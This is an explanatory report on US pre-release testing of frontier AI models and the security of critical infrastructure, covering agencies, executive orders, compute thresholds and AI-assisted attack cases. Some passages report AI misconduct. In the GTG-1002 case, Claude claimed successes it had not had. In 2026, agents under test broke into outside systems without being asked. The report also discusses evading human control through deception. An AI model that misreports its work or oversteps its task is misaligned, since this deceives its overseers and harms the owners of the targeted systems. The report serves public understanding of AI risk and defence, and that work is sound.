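# Government testing of frontier AI models before release, and the security of critical infrastructure

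## What government testing of AI models means, and what counts as critical infrastructure

In government testing of frontier AI models, public agencies examine the most capable AI systems before their developers release them. The United States has arranged such tests since 2024, mostly by agreement with the developers. Since 2026, the government has justified the tests mainly by the danger that attackers will use AI to break into the computers that run power grids, water plants, hospitals and banks. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for this purpose, including a classified test of models' hacking ability.

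Before a model is released, a government can learn a fair amount about whether it could help someone attack a power grid or a hospital. Testers can have the model look for flaws in software, or put it in a cyber range (a simulated computer network on which attacks harm nobody) and record how far its attacks get. They can also try prompts designed to get around its refusals.

Testing protects critical infrastructure only indirectly, by giving people time to act. Suppose testers find that a model can discover unknown flaws in a program many hospitals use and write code to exploit them. The developer can tighten the model's safeguards or limit who may use it. The program's maker can write a patch, and the hospitals can install it before attackers get a similar model. Each step depends on someone acting, and the last requires hospitals to have staff who install patches.

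Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, described the purpose more loosely in May 2025. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes him asking, "Has someone checked out this model? Is this a safe model?" He added that the government was not going to regulate. Testing can answer his first question but cannot settle the second, because each kind of test covers only part of what "safe" means.

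### What testers examine

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. A model drops off the frontier when rivals overtake it, even though its ability to write malicious code hasn't changed. Executive Order 14409 uses the term "covered frontier model" for a model whose hacking ability exceeds a classified threshold. The order leaves the threshold to the agencies, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes, so a developer cannot tell from the text alone whether its model is covered.

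A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when testers try to draw out its full ability. A model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out, so developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported this practice at the testing center of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. The center had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. If a model breaks into the test network, it has the ability to do so, but a failed attempt doesn't show that the ability is absent, because the testers may have given the model too little time or the wrong tools.

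A safeguard test checks whether a model's protections stop harmful use, so testers need those protections switched on, as they will be for customers. One recent benchmark, DualChem, bears on both capability and safeguards. The company Scale AI built it with the NIST center, and it consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* gives Scale's results for roughly 30 frontier models. On capability, the models were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. On safeguards, the models answered most of the questions that they had themselves recognized as potentially dual-use. Scale's business is building tests, so it has an interest in governments wanting more of them, but the two findings are distinct, as one would expect, because a developer could fix a model's safeguards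 without changing its capability.

Neither figure shows how much a real person would gain. For that, evaluators speak of "uplift", the help a model gives a user beyond what the user already knows, and an accuracy score on written questions is only indirect evidence of it. The measurement is unsettled enough that the NIST center asked for public comment on a draft about it on 24 November 2026, under the title *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), from NIST. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the federal government's official term for AI since September 2026.)

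An audit examines the company. An auditor might check whether it limits access to its unreleased models, whether its alarms work, and whether it follows its own rules. In October 2026 three federal bodies advised developers to have independent outside auditors assess their control, monitoring and incident-detection procedures, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A well-run company can pass such an audit and still own a model with formidable hacking skills, because the audit doesn't measure what the model can do.

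### What "before deployment" can mean

Pre-deployment testing is the examination of a model before a stated release. The phrase hides a choice, because a model passes through several stages, and outsiders gain access to it by degrees:

1. In training, the developer is still adjusting the model. Outsiders have no access, but the model may already be able to act on other computers if the developer gives it tools and a network connection.
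2. In internal use, employees work with the model inside the company, perhaps as an agent that runs tasks by itself for hours.
3. In a release to partners, selected outside organizations get the model early.
4. In a public release, anyone may use the model, but it runs on computers that the developer controls. The developer can watch for misuse, add safeguards or withdraw the model.
5. In a release of weights, the developer publishes the numbers that training has produced and that make up the model. Anyone can copy them, run them privately and try to strip out the safeguards. The developer cannot call the copies back.

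Federal arrangements apply at different points on this list. Under the agreements that Edwards described, which the NIST center signed in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, government evaluators can assess models before public release and test them again afterwards. Executive Order 14409 is tied to an earlier event, release to "other trusted partners". Its framework would let a developer give the government access for up to 30 days before that release, and ask for a ruling on a model still under development. A model that partners have used for weeks may therefore be "pre-deployment" under the agreements but already released under the order. The October 2026 guidance applies even earlier, during training and evaluation, when agents with reduced safeguards might act outside their instructions.

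Government testers often finish assessing open-weight models only after their release. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June 2026, and the NIST center completed its assessment afterwards, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Defenders can still learn from such an assessment what attackers may now have, but it comes too late to prevent the release. The government also tests models as a buyer. NIST lists an agreement to evaluate models at the point of procurement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies. This testing may keep a bad product out of government offices, but it doesn't affect who else can use it.

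### Critical infrastructure

The U.S. legal definition of critical infrastructure dates from the weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Section 5195c(e) of title 42 of the U.S. Code, part of the section titled *Critical infrastructures protection*, covers physical and virtual "systems and assets" that the country depends on so heavily that losing them would have "a debilitating impact" on at least one of three things: its security, its economic security, or the health and safety of the public. The same section makes it national policy that disruptions be rare, brief and limited in area, and that government and private organizations work together on this.

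The test is based on consequences, and agencies have found it hard to apply. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that when the Department of Homeland Security tried to list the assets that met the test, its database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006. The entries included petting zoos and water parks along with nuclear plants and dams. After Congress tightened the rules, a separate priority list held 1,404 assets in May 2021, with 88 in the top class.

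For everyday purposes the government works with 16 sectors, each with a lead agency. The present list is as follows.

| Lead agency | Sectors |
| --- | --- |
| Homeland Security | Chemical; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste |
| Homeland Security with the General Services Administration | Government facilities |
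| Homeland Security with Transportation | Transportation systems |
| Defense | Defense industrial base |
| Energy | Energy |
| Treasury | Financial services |
| Agriculture | Food and agriculture |
| Health and Human Services | Health care and public health |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater systems |

Executive Order 14409 does not define critical infrastructure, but its examples of operators are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. A single rural hospital would probably fail the statutory test, since its loss would not debilitate the country. The sector list, in which operators largely place themselves, therefore seems a better guide to what the order means than the statute's wording. There is a practical case for reading the term broadly, because a flaw in one widely used product can expose hundreds of small operators at once.

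Small failures can also spread. The Congressional Research Service cites a fire at a small gas pumping station in rural Michigan on the coldest day of January 2019. The governor asked residents to turn down their thermostats to keep the whole gas distribution system from collapsing, and carmakers temporarily stopped production. No attacker was involved, and the utility's own investigation found that it had maintained the equipment properly.

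The utility in that case was a private business. Private companies own "much" of the country's critical infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service, and more than 80 percent of its energy infrastructure, according to a federal figure reproduced in the National Security Archive's *Critical Infrastructure*. The owners, not the government, have final responsibility for reducing the risk to their own assets. They also pay the up-front cost, while other people bear much of the damage from a failure. A federal agency that learns of a dangerous flaw therefore usually cannot fix it, but it can warn the owner and offer help.

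An attacker may target two kinds of computer system at any of these companies. Office systems handle email, billing, payroll and records. Operational technology controls physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. A fault in operational technology can flood a plant or cut off a town's water or power, and operators are often slow to patch it because patching may mean shutting down the equipment. Attacks on office systems can also disrupt essential services. A hospital that loses its patient records may have to turn ambulances away even if every ventilator still works. Executive Order 14409 refers to "information systems" and "software vulnerabilities" but does not mention operational technology. Whether the classified test covers operational technology matters a good deal to utilities, because a model that can break into an office network can't necessarily open a circuit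 breaker.

### The agencies

The NIST center is the government's civilian testing office and the developers' main point of contact in the government. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Department, NIST's parent department, announced in the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It got its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the White House order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026).

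The second renaming changed little besides the name. The center's current page repeats almost word for word the functions that the Department of Commerce listed in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models. According to Edwards, the May 2026 agreements also support testing in classified settings, with evaluators from other agencies.

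The National Security Agency (NSA) is the signals-intelligence and code-breaking agency of the Department of Defense, which the order calls by its secondary name, the Department of War. Under the order, the NSA's director decides, after consulting others, which models count as covered. The agency also has a unit for securing AI, now named the Super Intelligence Security Center, which ExecutiveGov says co-developed the October 2026 guidance.

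The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created in 2018 within the Department of Homeland Security, coordinates the protection of all 16 sectors. It can issue binding directives only to federal civilian agencies. A power company, by contrast, can get advice and free services such as vulnerability scanning. CISA can also subpoena internet providers to identify the owner of an exposed system, so that it can warn the owner. The Congressional Research Service cites press reports from spring 2025 that CISA might lose a third of its workforce, which puts its capacity in some doubt.

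The Treasury is the lead agency for banks and other financial firms. The order gives it the wider task of forming a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The National Cyber Director, a White House official, mainly consults with the other agencies on the clearinghouse, the framework and the NSA's rulings. NIST also has only a consulting role in the framework, through its director. The order does not name the NIST center, which has the longest record of testing models with their developers, so the center has no guaranteed place in the new scheme.

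### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to executive branch officials. Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* describes it as a directive to take or stop some action, citing the authority behind it. The president can use an order to direct the NSA to build a test, but the order cannot by itself require a company to submit a model to that test. To require that, the president needs a power granted by the Constitution or, in practice, by an act of Congress.

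A federal law lets the Secretary of Energy order electricity grid operators to take emergency measures once a grid security emergency has been declared, and private operators must obey. Executive Order 14409 cites no comparable power over AI developers. It states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Its standard closing provisions make it subject to existing law and available funds, and give no one a right to enforce it against the government in court.

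This limit applied even to the order on the name "super intelligence". The order, which the Hindustan Times printed in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, sets the wording agencies are to use in their own documents. For now, the new term has the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in existing law, so the NIST center's new name doesn't indicate how capable the models are. The president could not put a new definition into the statutes himself, so he asked his staff for a proposal to Congress.

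A president can also easily undo an executive order without a vote in Congress. President Biden's order on AI of 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute, to impose reporting duties on some developers. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A later president could end the 2026 framework in the same way.

### Timeline

- 26 October 2001: The Critical Infrastructures Protection Act becomes law.
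- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110.
- 3 June 2025: The Commerce Department announces that the US AI Safety Institute will become CAISI.
- 5 May 2026: NIST announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- 2 June 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- 29 September 2026: President Trump signs the order on the term "super intelligence".
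- 16 October 2026: The NIST center, the NSA and CISA publish practices for incidents during training and evaluation.

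## How AI could be used to attack critical infrastructure

Officials who warn that AI endangers power grids or water plants may mean any of several dangers. A criminal might use a chatbot to write malicious code. An AI agent might carry out an entire break-in without human guidance. AI might find flaws in common software faster than programmers can fix them. Attackers might also tamper with an AI system that a utility uses to run its equipment, or that system might fail on its own.

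The classified test under Executive Order 14409 leaves out the risk that AI could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

### The threat models

In April 2024, the Department of Homeland Security issued guidance, called for by President Biden's AI order, that sorted the dangers into three categories. *CISA guidelines to protect critical infrastructure against AI-based threats* (Paganini, 2024) lists them as "Attacks Using AI", "Attacks Targeting AI Systems" and "Failures in AI Design and Implementation". The categories matter for pre-release testing because testing a new model gives evidence on some of these dangers and almost none on others.

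| Danger | Category in the 2024 guidance | What a test before release can show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI helps a human attacker | Attacks using AI | Which parts of the work the model can do on request |
| AI runs an attack by itself | Attacks using AI | How far the model gets without help |
| AI finds flaws faster than people repair them | Attacks using AI | How readily the model finds flaws, though not how soon anyone will patch them |
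| Attackers tamper with AI that an operator uses | Attacks targeting AI systems | Little, unless the operator uses the tested model |
| AI that an operator uses fails | Failures in AI design and implementation | Little, since much depends on how the operator set it up |

The guidance covered attacks using AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures. Hogan Lovells' *Security Snippets*, a law firm's summary, lists several attacks using AI, including malware that operates by itself, deceptive messages, break-ins through suppliers and physical attacks by autonomous machines. Attacks on AI systems include corrupting a system's data and cutting off its service. The failures include poor maintenance, staff who rely on a tool too much or too little, and "brittleness", the tendency of a system to break down in conditions its makers didn't plan for.

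Suppose a water company uses AI to set chlorine doses from sensor readings. An intruder could feed the system false readings, which would be an attack on AI. The system could also fail without an attacker, for example by choosing a bad dose after a flood because it has never dealt with such muddy water. The NSA's test would miss both problems because neither depends on how well the newest frontier model can hack, so the company would have to test its own system.

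AI that helps an attacker differs from AI that attacks by itself in how many decisions a person still makes. In November 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described a spying campaign that it called GTG-1002 and blamed on a group backed by the Chinese state. The group used Claude against about 30 organizations and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude also reported successes it hadn't had, such as obtaining login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

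Those figures are Anthropic's own, and outsiders could not examine the logs behind them. The targets included financial institutions and chemical manufacturers, which belong to the government's 16 critical infrastructure sectors, but the attackers were trying to steal information, and Anthropic reported no attempt to disrupt equipment. GTG-1002 is good evidence that AI can do most of the work of a break-in under human direction. It is weaker evidence that AI can carry out attacks with no human in charge, although in 2026 some AI agents broke into outside systems without being asked to while their developers were testing them.

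Using AI to find flaws is a separate threat because the attack itself does not have to involve AI. Once someone knows of a flaw, an ordinary attacker with ordinary tools may be able to exploit it.

### From a capable model to a stopped pump

At a typical water utility, a guarded connection joins the office network to the control network that runs the pumps. An outside attacker has to break into the office network, cross into the control network, learn what the equipment does, and make it malfunction long enough to cause harm. An AI model that is very good at one of these steps may be of little use at the next.

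States have for years managed the first step of an attack, getting into the network, without AI. In February 2024 CISA, the NSA, the FBI and allied agencies warned that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group working for the Chinese state, had entered the networks of American communications, energy, transportation and water organizations. It had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies judged that the group was "pre-positioning", or gaining access in advance so that it could disrupt control equipment in a crisis. The NSA's *News & Highlights* also lists an advisory on QTFY, a China-linked group that targets military systems and critical infrastructure. Any claim about what AI adds has to be compared with what states can already do without it. AI may mostly help a patient government with trained staff work faster, but it could give an amateur abilities that would otherwise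 take years to learn.

The best-documented use of AI in an attack on a utility took place in Monterrey, Mexico. An unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organizations between December 2025 and February 2026, and in January entered the office network of the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility. Gambit Security, a research firm, recovered the attacker's materials and asked Dragos, which specializes in protecting industrial equipment, to investigate the utility's case. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 files, most of them attack scripts written by AI. The attacker used Claude to plan the work and write the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to turn the collected data into organized Spanish text.

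The attacker had shown no earlier interest in control equipment. When the attacker asked Claude to survey the office network, Claude identified a server that connected that network to the control systems and rated it a valuable target. This took hours, and Dragos says people working by hand need considerably longer. Claude then ran an automated attempt to log in to the server, which failed. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control network by another route.

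There is evidence of AI helping with the second step, as far as reaching the entrance to the control network but not getting through it. Dragos adds that the techniques were all publicly known and that current models bring no new abilities specific to control systems. It had not observed attackers using autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure. Dragos recommends that utilities monitor their control networks as well as guard the entrance, which is the sort of service it sells. But because it has an interest in alarming customers, its finding that AI had done less than people feared is more believable. The Monterrey case is weaker evidence than GTG-1002 that AI helps attackers break in initially, because the AI work Dragos describes at the utility begins after the attacker was already inside.

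The evidence that AI could help with the third step, knowledge of the process, is mostly inference. An attacker who recognizes that a server leads to the pumps still has much more to learn, such as which pump feeds which district and what the night shift would notice. A model can read manuals quickly, and in Monterrey Claude researched the server's documentation. A model could probably also make sense of a plant's own drawings and procedures if it found them on the office network. Dragos expects attackers to need less and less expertise as models get better at interpreting industrial software, but this is a forecast, and there is no evidence from Monterrey that a model worked out how to disrupt a plant.

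People have achieved the last step, a physical effect, with no known help from AI. McLaughlin (2026) reported in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* that on Monday 27 July 2026 an operator in Braham, Minnesota, a city of about 1,700 people, found that the pump at the water treatment plant had stopped. Attackers had hit more than 30 water systems in the state. Most of the confirmed attacks involved the technology that utilities use to monitor and control equipment remotely, according to Fortune (2026), whose account of the state's findings does not mention AI. The attackers targeted the control equipment directly and left the office networks alone, TechRadar (2026) reported, so they did not need the second step.

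The damage was small. Braham asked residents to use less water for a few hours. Its staff isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*. Nobody lost service because the water tower usually holds a two-day supply. In Plymouth, a larger city, officials found compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations, disconnected them and ran the equipment by hand. Minnesota counted a system as "impacted" if investigators had confirmed malicious activity there, and many of those systems kept delivering water as usual.

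Storage tanks and manual controls give a water utility's staff time to respond, so an attacker who wants to cut off people's water has to defeat the staff as well as the computers. An attacker could also try to hit many places at once to exhaust the people who would help. The Minnesota attackers did this on a modest scale, and the FBI said that utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026). AI could plausibly make such widespread attacks easier, since one operator could direct many copies of a model against many small utilities. This may be the most worrying use of AI against water systems, but nobody has documented a case.

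American intelligence agencies assessed that Iran was likely behind the Minnesota attacks, several officials told reporters (*U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In early August the federal government had still not officially confirmed this.

### Mythos Preview and the repair backlog

Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and held it back from the public, offering it first to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. Much of the official alarm about AI and software flaws in 2026 stems from the company's statements about this model. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), all at Anthropic, reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could, on request, find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.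 They reported thousands of flaws of high or critical severity, and the oldest flaw they had found was 27 years old. They also reported that engineers with no security training had asked the model for working attack code overnight and received it by morning.

One of their experiments indicates how quickly the ability had grown. The team gave Mythos Preview a set of already patched flaws in the Firefox browser. The company's earlier model, Opus 4.6, had turned these flaws into working attack code only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

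At that point outsiders could check very little, because more than 99 percent of the flaws had no patch yet and Anthropic withheld the details. It published digital fingerprints of some reports so that it could later prove it had them in April. Contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 reports and gave 89 percent of them the same severity rating as the model. Carlini and colleagues used this result to estimate that the full collection contained over a thousand critical flaws. But Anthropic sent the most severe findings to its reviewers first, so the 198 reports were probably not typical of the rest.

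Six weeks later, more of the model's findings had been checked, and its severity ratings looked less reliable. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview had by then scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects (programs whose code anyone may read and reuse) and found 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which it rated high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, assessed 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 1,587 were real. They confirmed 1,094, or 62 percent, as high or critical. That is still a large number of serious flaws in widely used software. Nobody had assessed the other 4,450 in the same way.

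Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched only 75. Some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to design fixes. The patch count was early, since maintainers customarily get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, but Anthropic said the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking and repairing them.

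About five months after the launch, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, reviewed Anthropic's public ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Anthropic by then claimed 26,153 findings, of which the ledger showed 202 as fixed. Most of the findings had never reached a maintainer, because people have to review them first, so dividing the fixes by that total would understate the repair rate. Of the 2,736 findings in the ledger, about 7 percent were fixed. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 as patched, more than twice the ledger's figure. Among flaws that both the model and the maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5 percent high or critical, compared with 51.3 percent for the maintainers.

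Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that it is "just not true" that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models. He also objected to a company withholding its data while asking for trust, though his short post gave no comparison of its own. Outside evidence suggests that Mythos Preview is better at least than Anthropic's earlier model, Opus 4.6. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. If Schneier is right and other models do as well, the problem for infrastructure is worse, because limiting access to one model would protect less.

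The sceptics and Anthropic agree that AI finds flaws much faster than people fix them. A utility can remain at risk after a fix is released, because attackers can learn from the patch where the flaw was and exploit it in every system that has not installed the patch. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) attributes a large share of real-world harm to known flaws of this kind, and calls the interval before everyone has updated the "patch gap". Control equipment tends to have a long patch gap because operators are slow to update it. A model that quickly turns a published patch into an attack may therefore be more dangerous to a water company than a model that finds new flaws.

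It is less clear how many of the flaws affect control equipment. The examples Anthropic has described in detail are in operating systems, browsers and shared software components. Utilities use plenty of such software in their offices, and some of it is built into industrial devices, but the number of flaws found in open-source projects doesn't show how many could be used to stop a pump.

### The cryptographic discoveries

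On 3 December 2026, after a meeting with companies that had signed the administration's AI accord, the White House said that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (CNA, 2026). The NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director had used the same words in a joint statement the day before. Neither statement identified the discoveries.

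Utilities use cryptography to keep remote connections private and to check that software updates come from the manufacturer. Common methods such as RSA depend on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. A large enough quantum computer could solve them, though nobody has built one yet. NIST therefore published replacement standards for post-quantum cryptography in 2024. Two of these, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular arrangements of points in a very large number of dimensions.

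The obvious candidate for the unnamed discoveries is a result Anthropic published on 30 November. The company released four papers on lattices and credited the findings to unreleased Claude models. The main paper describes a way for a quantum computer to solve some of the problems behind the two standards "asymptotically faster" than earlier methods, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. This means the work grows more slowly as keys get longer, but the new method is faster than existing attacks only at enormous key sizes and is far slower at the sizes people use.

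Three independent researchers who had read the paper called the attack completely impractical, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). The attack does not affect RSA encryption, and it would need a quantum computer with at least 2^1000 qubits (the basic units of such a machine), far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Specialists still took the result seriously. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, outside researchers who assessed the papers, expected someone to improve the attack soon but said it was an open question whether improvements could ever break the real standards. It advised organizations to keep moving to post-quantum methods and to combine schemes based on different mathematics. Anthropic had already disclosed in July that it had used Mythos Preview to find an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature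 scheme.

It is uncertain whether the government meant these lattice results. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) points out that the NSA referred to "companies" in the plural, and that its guidance left the lattice-based standards unchanged. The agencies' advice also doesn't fit Anthropic's paper well. A weakness in lattices gives some reason to doubt the new standards, yet the NSA told operators of sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to those standards. That would make more sense if the companies had found a weakness in the older methods.

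Some remarks from people close to the matter also suggest a new discovery in breaking encryption. Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that organizations must meet their deadlines "because of the new discovery", and the head of the internet company Cloudflare moved his own target from 2029 to 2027 "based on new information". WSVN's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems* reports both remarks. However, the NSA's guidance suggests RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap for systems that can't yet change, which would be strange advice if someone had broken it. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who say there is no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption. A company may have an unpublished result of limited reach, but this is a guess.

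The NSA did call the discoveries, taken together with quantum computing, a "significant threat". The two descriptions are compatible if the danger is some years off. Adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, and the agencies behind the joint statement expect criminals and hostile states to get AI with these abilities, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. It names energy and health care among the sectors that need to upgrade. Utilities have a particular reason to start early, because the NSA warned that owners who buy equipment without quantum-resistant protection could have to replace it later at great cost.

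### Old weaknesses and better defenses

AI is arguably a distraction from the security problems utilities already have, because attackers don't need a frontier model to exploit controllers left reachable from the internet. Four days before the Minnesota attack, CISA warned that hackers linked to Iran were breaking into such controllers. According to TechRadar, operators had mostly ignored earlier versions of the same advice. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, also attributed the risk to exposed control systems, particularly at small utilities with few security staff.

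Ordinary precautions mattered even in the Monterrey case, where the attacker had AI. WaterISAC, which water utilities use to share security information, concluded that AI-enabled attacks "are not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated". The NSA also seems to think ordinary precautions help. In September 2026 it recommended basic security habits as effective against AI-enhanced targeting, according to a title listed among its *Press Releases & Statements*.

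Old weaknesses have survived partly because few people had the skill or patience to exploit them at a small-town waterworks. WaterISAC says AI is making common weaknesses easier and faster to exploit and is enlarging the pool of possible attackers. If so, the sceptics could be underestimating the number of attacks, even though they are right about how the attacks work.

AI also helps defenders, because programmers can use it to find and fix the same flaws that attackers look for. Mozilla's 271 repairs show that a well-staffed organization can keep up. Carlini and colleagues compare AI models with fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard defensive tool. The team expects AI to eventually favor defenders too, after a transition that "may be tumultuous".

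I find the comparison reasonable for companies that write software, and less so for a town of 1,700 people.

 

Better flaw-finding helps Braham only if the maker of its pump controllers and its own small staff both act before an attacker does.

The sceptical case also suggests limits to what testing the newest models can achieve. The Monterrey attacker used commercial AI tools and publicly known techniques. A threshold that catches only the most capable hacking models could let through models that can still find a badly protected gateway. Testing before release looks most useful against the rarer danger of a model that finds serious new flaws in widely used software. It would do much less to protect a utility whose controllers anyone can reach from the internet.

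## Federal testing and reporting before 2026

Before 2026, whether federal rules applied to an AI model depended mainly on how much computing power its developer used to train it, not on how well it could hack. The rules required large developers to report on tests they had run themselves. Government staff tested a model only if its developer agreed. The reporting requirement ended when the presidency changed hands in January 2025, but the voluntary tests continued and later included more companies.

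### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order of October 2023, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), mainly targeted "dual-use foundation models". It defined these as models trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, in which a model learns to predict parts of the data without labels written by people. They also had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, or weights, and be usable in a wide range of contexts. Finally, they had to perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that they did.

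The definition gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations" by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in many kinds of target; and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from accessing the dangerous abilities.

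The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing such models or intended to. As printed in the Federal Register (2023), it called for information on training plans and the security around them, on who held the model's weights and how they protected them, and on the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and harmful behavior. Until NIST published guidance on red-teaming, companies had to report any tests they had run on four subjects:

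- lowering the barrier to biological weapons
- finding software vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- the model's ability to copy or spread itself

This part of the order required companies to hand over test results, but it did not require them to run any tests or to let the government run them. A company that had never checked whether its model could write malicious code had no result to report. The largest developers already ran such tests, so this probably mattered more for newcomers. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute at George Mason University, therefore overstates the order's reach when it describes this part as imposing "AI model testing and reporting requirements".

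A separate provision dealt with foreign hackers who might rent American computers to train their own models. It directed Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud providers to report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The president relied on his emergency economic powers and on a national emergency over cyberattacks declared in 2015. Commerce proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not completed it a year later.

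### The 10^26 threshold

Companies had to report plans for models that did not exist yet and so could not be tested for hacking ability. The order therefore based the reporting duty on the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which a company could calculate in advance. The interim threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

The usual estimate for a language model is six operations per parameter per training token (a token is a word or a piece of one). When the model processes a token, it performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, which adds four. For a model with 1 trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens, the sum is:

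6 × (1 × 10^12) × (1.7 × 10^13) = 1.02 × 10^26

This model exceeds the threshold by 2 percent. If the developer stopped training at 16 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10^25 operations and the model would fall below the threshold, though there's no reason to expect the last trillion tokens to turn a harmless model into a dangerous one. The total would also halve if a multiplication followed by an addition counted as one operation. Commerce later proposed to count the pair as two, in line with industry practice.

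The example assumes a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token. Many recent models have a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only a fraction of the parameters on each token. If the same trillion-parameter model used 100 billion parameters per token, its training would take about 1.02 × 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold.

The Commerce Department acknowledged in September 2024 that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, for example, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 3.8 × 10^25 operations by the same formula. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold ten times lower.

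A compute threshold can give the government early notice of a model, because developers budget for computing power months ahead and can report their plans before training starts. Large training runs also need large groups of connected machines, which are hard to hide. The order required owners to report any cluster with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so a month is more realistic. With both kinds of report, the government could compare the reported models with the clusters able to train them.

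The amount of computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to its hacking ability. Developers keep getting the same performance from less computing power, so the models below a fixed threshold become more capable each year. A developer can also get better performance without a training run over 10^26 operations, by training a small model on the outputs of a larger one or by letting a finished model work longer on each problem.

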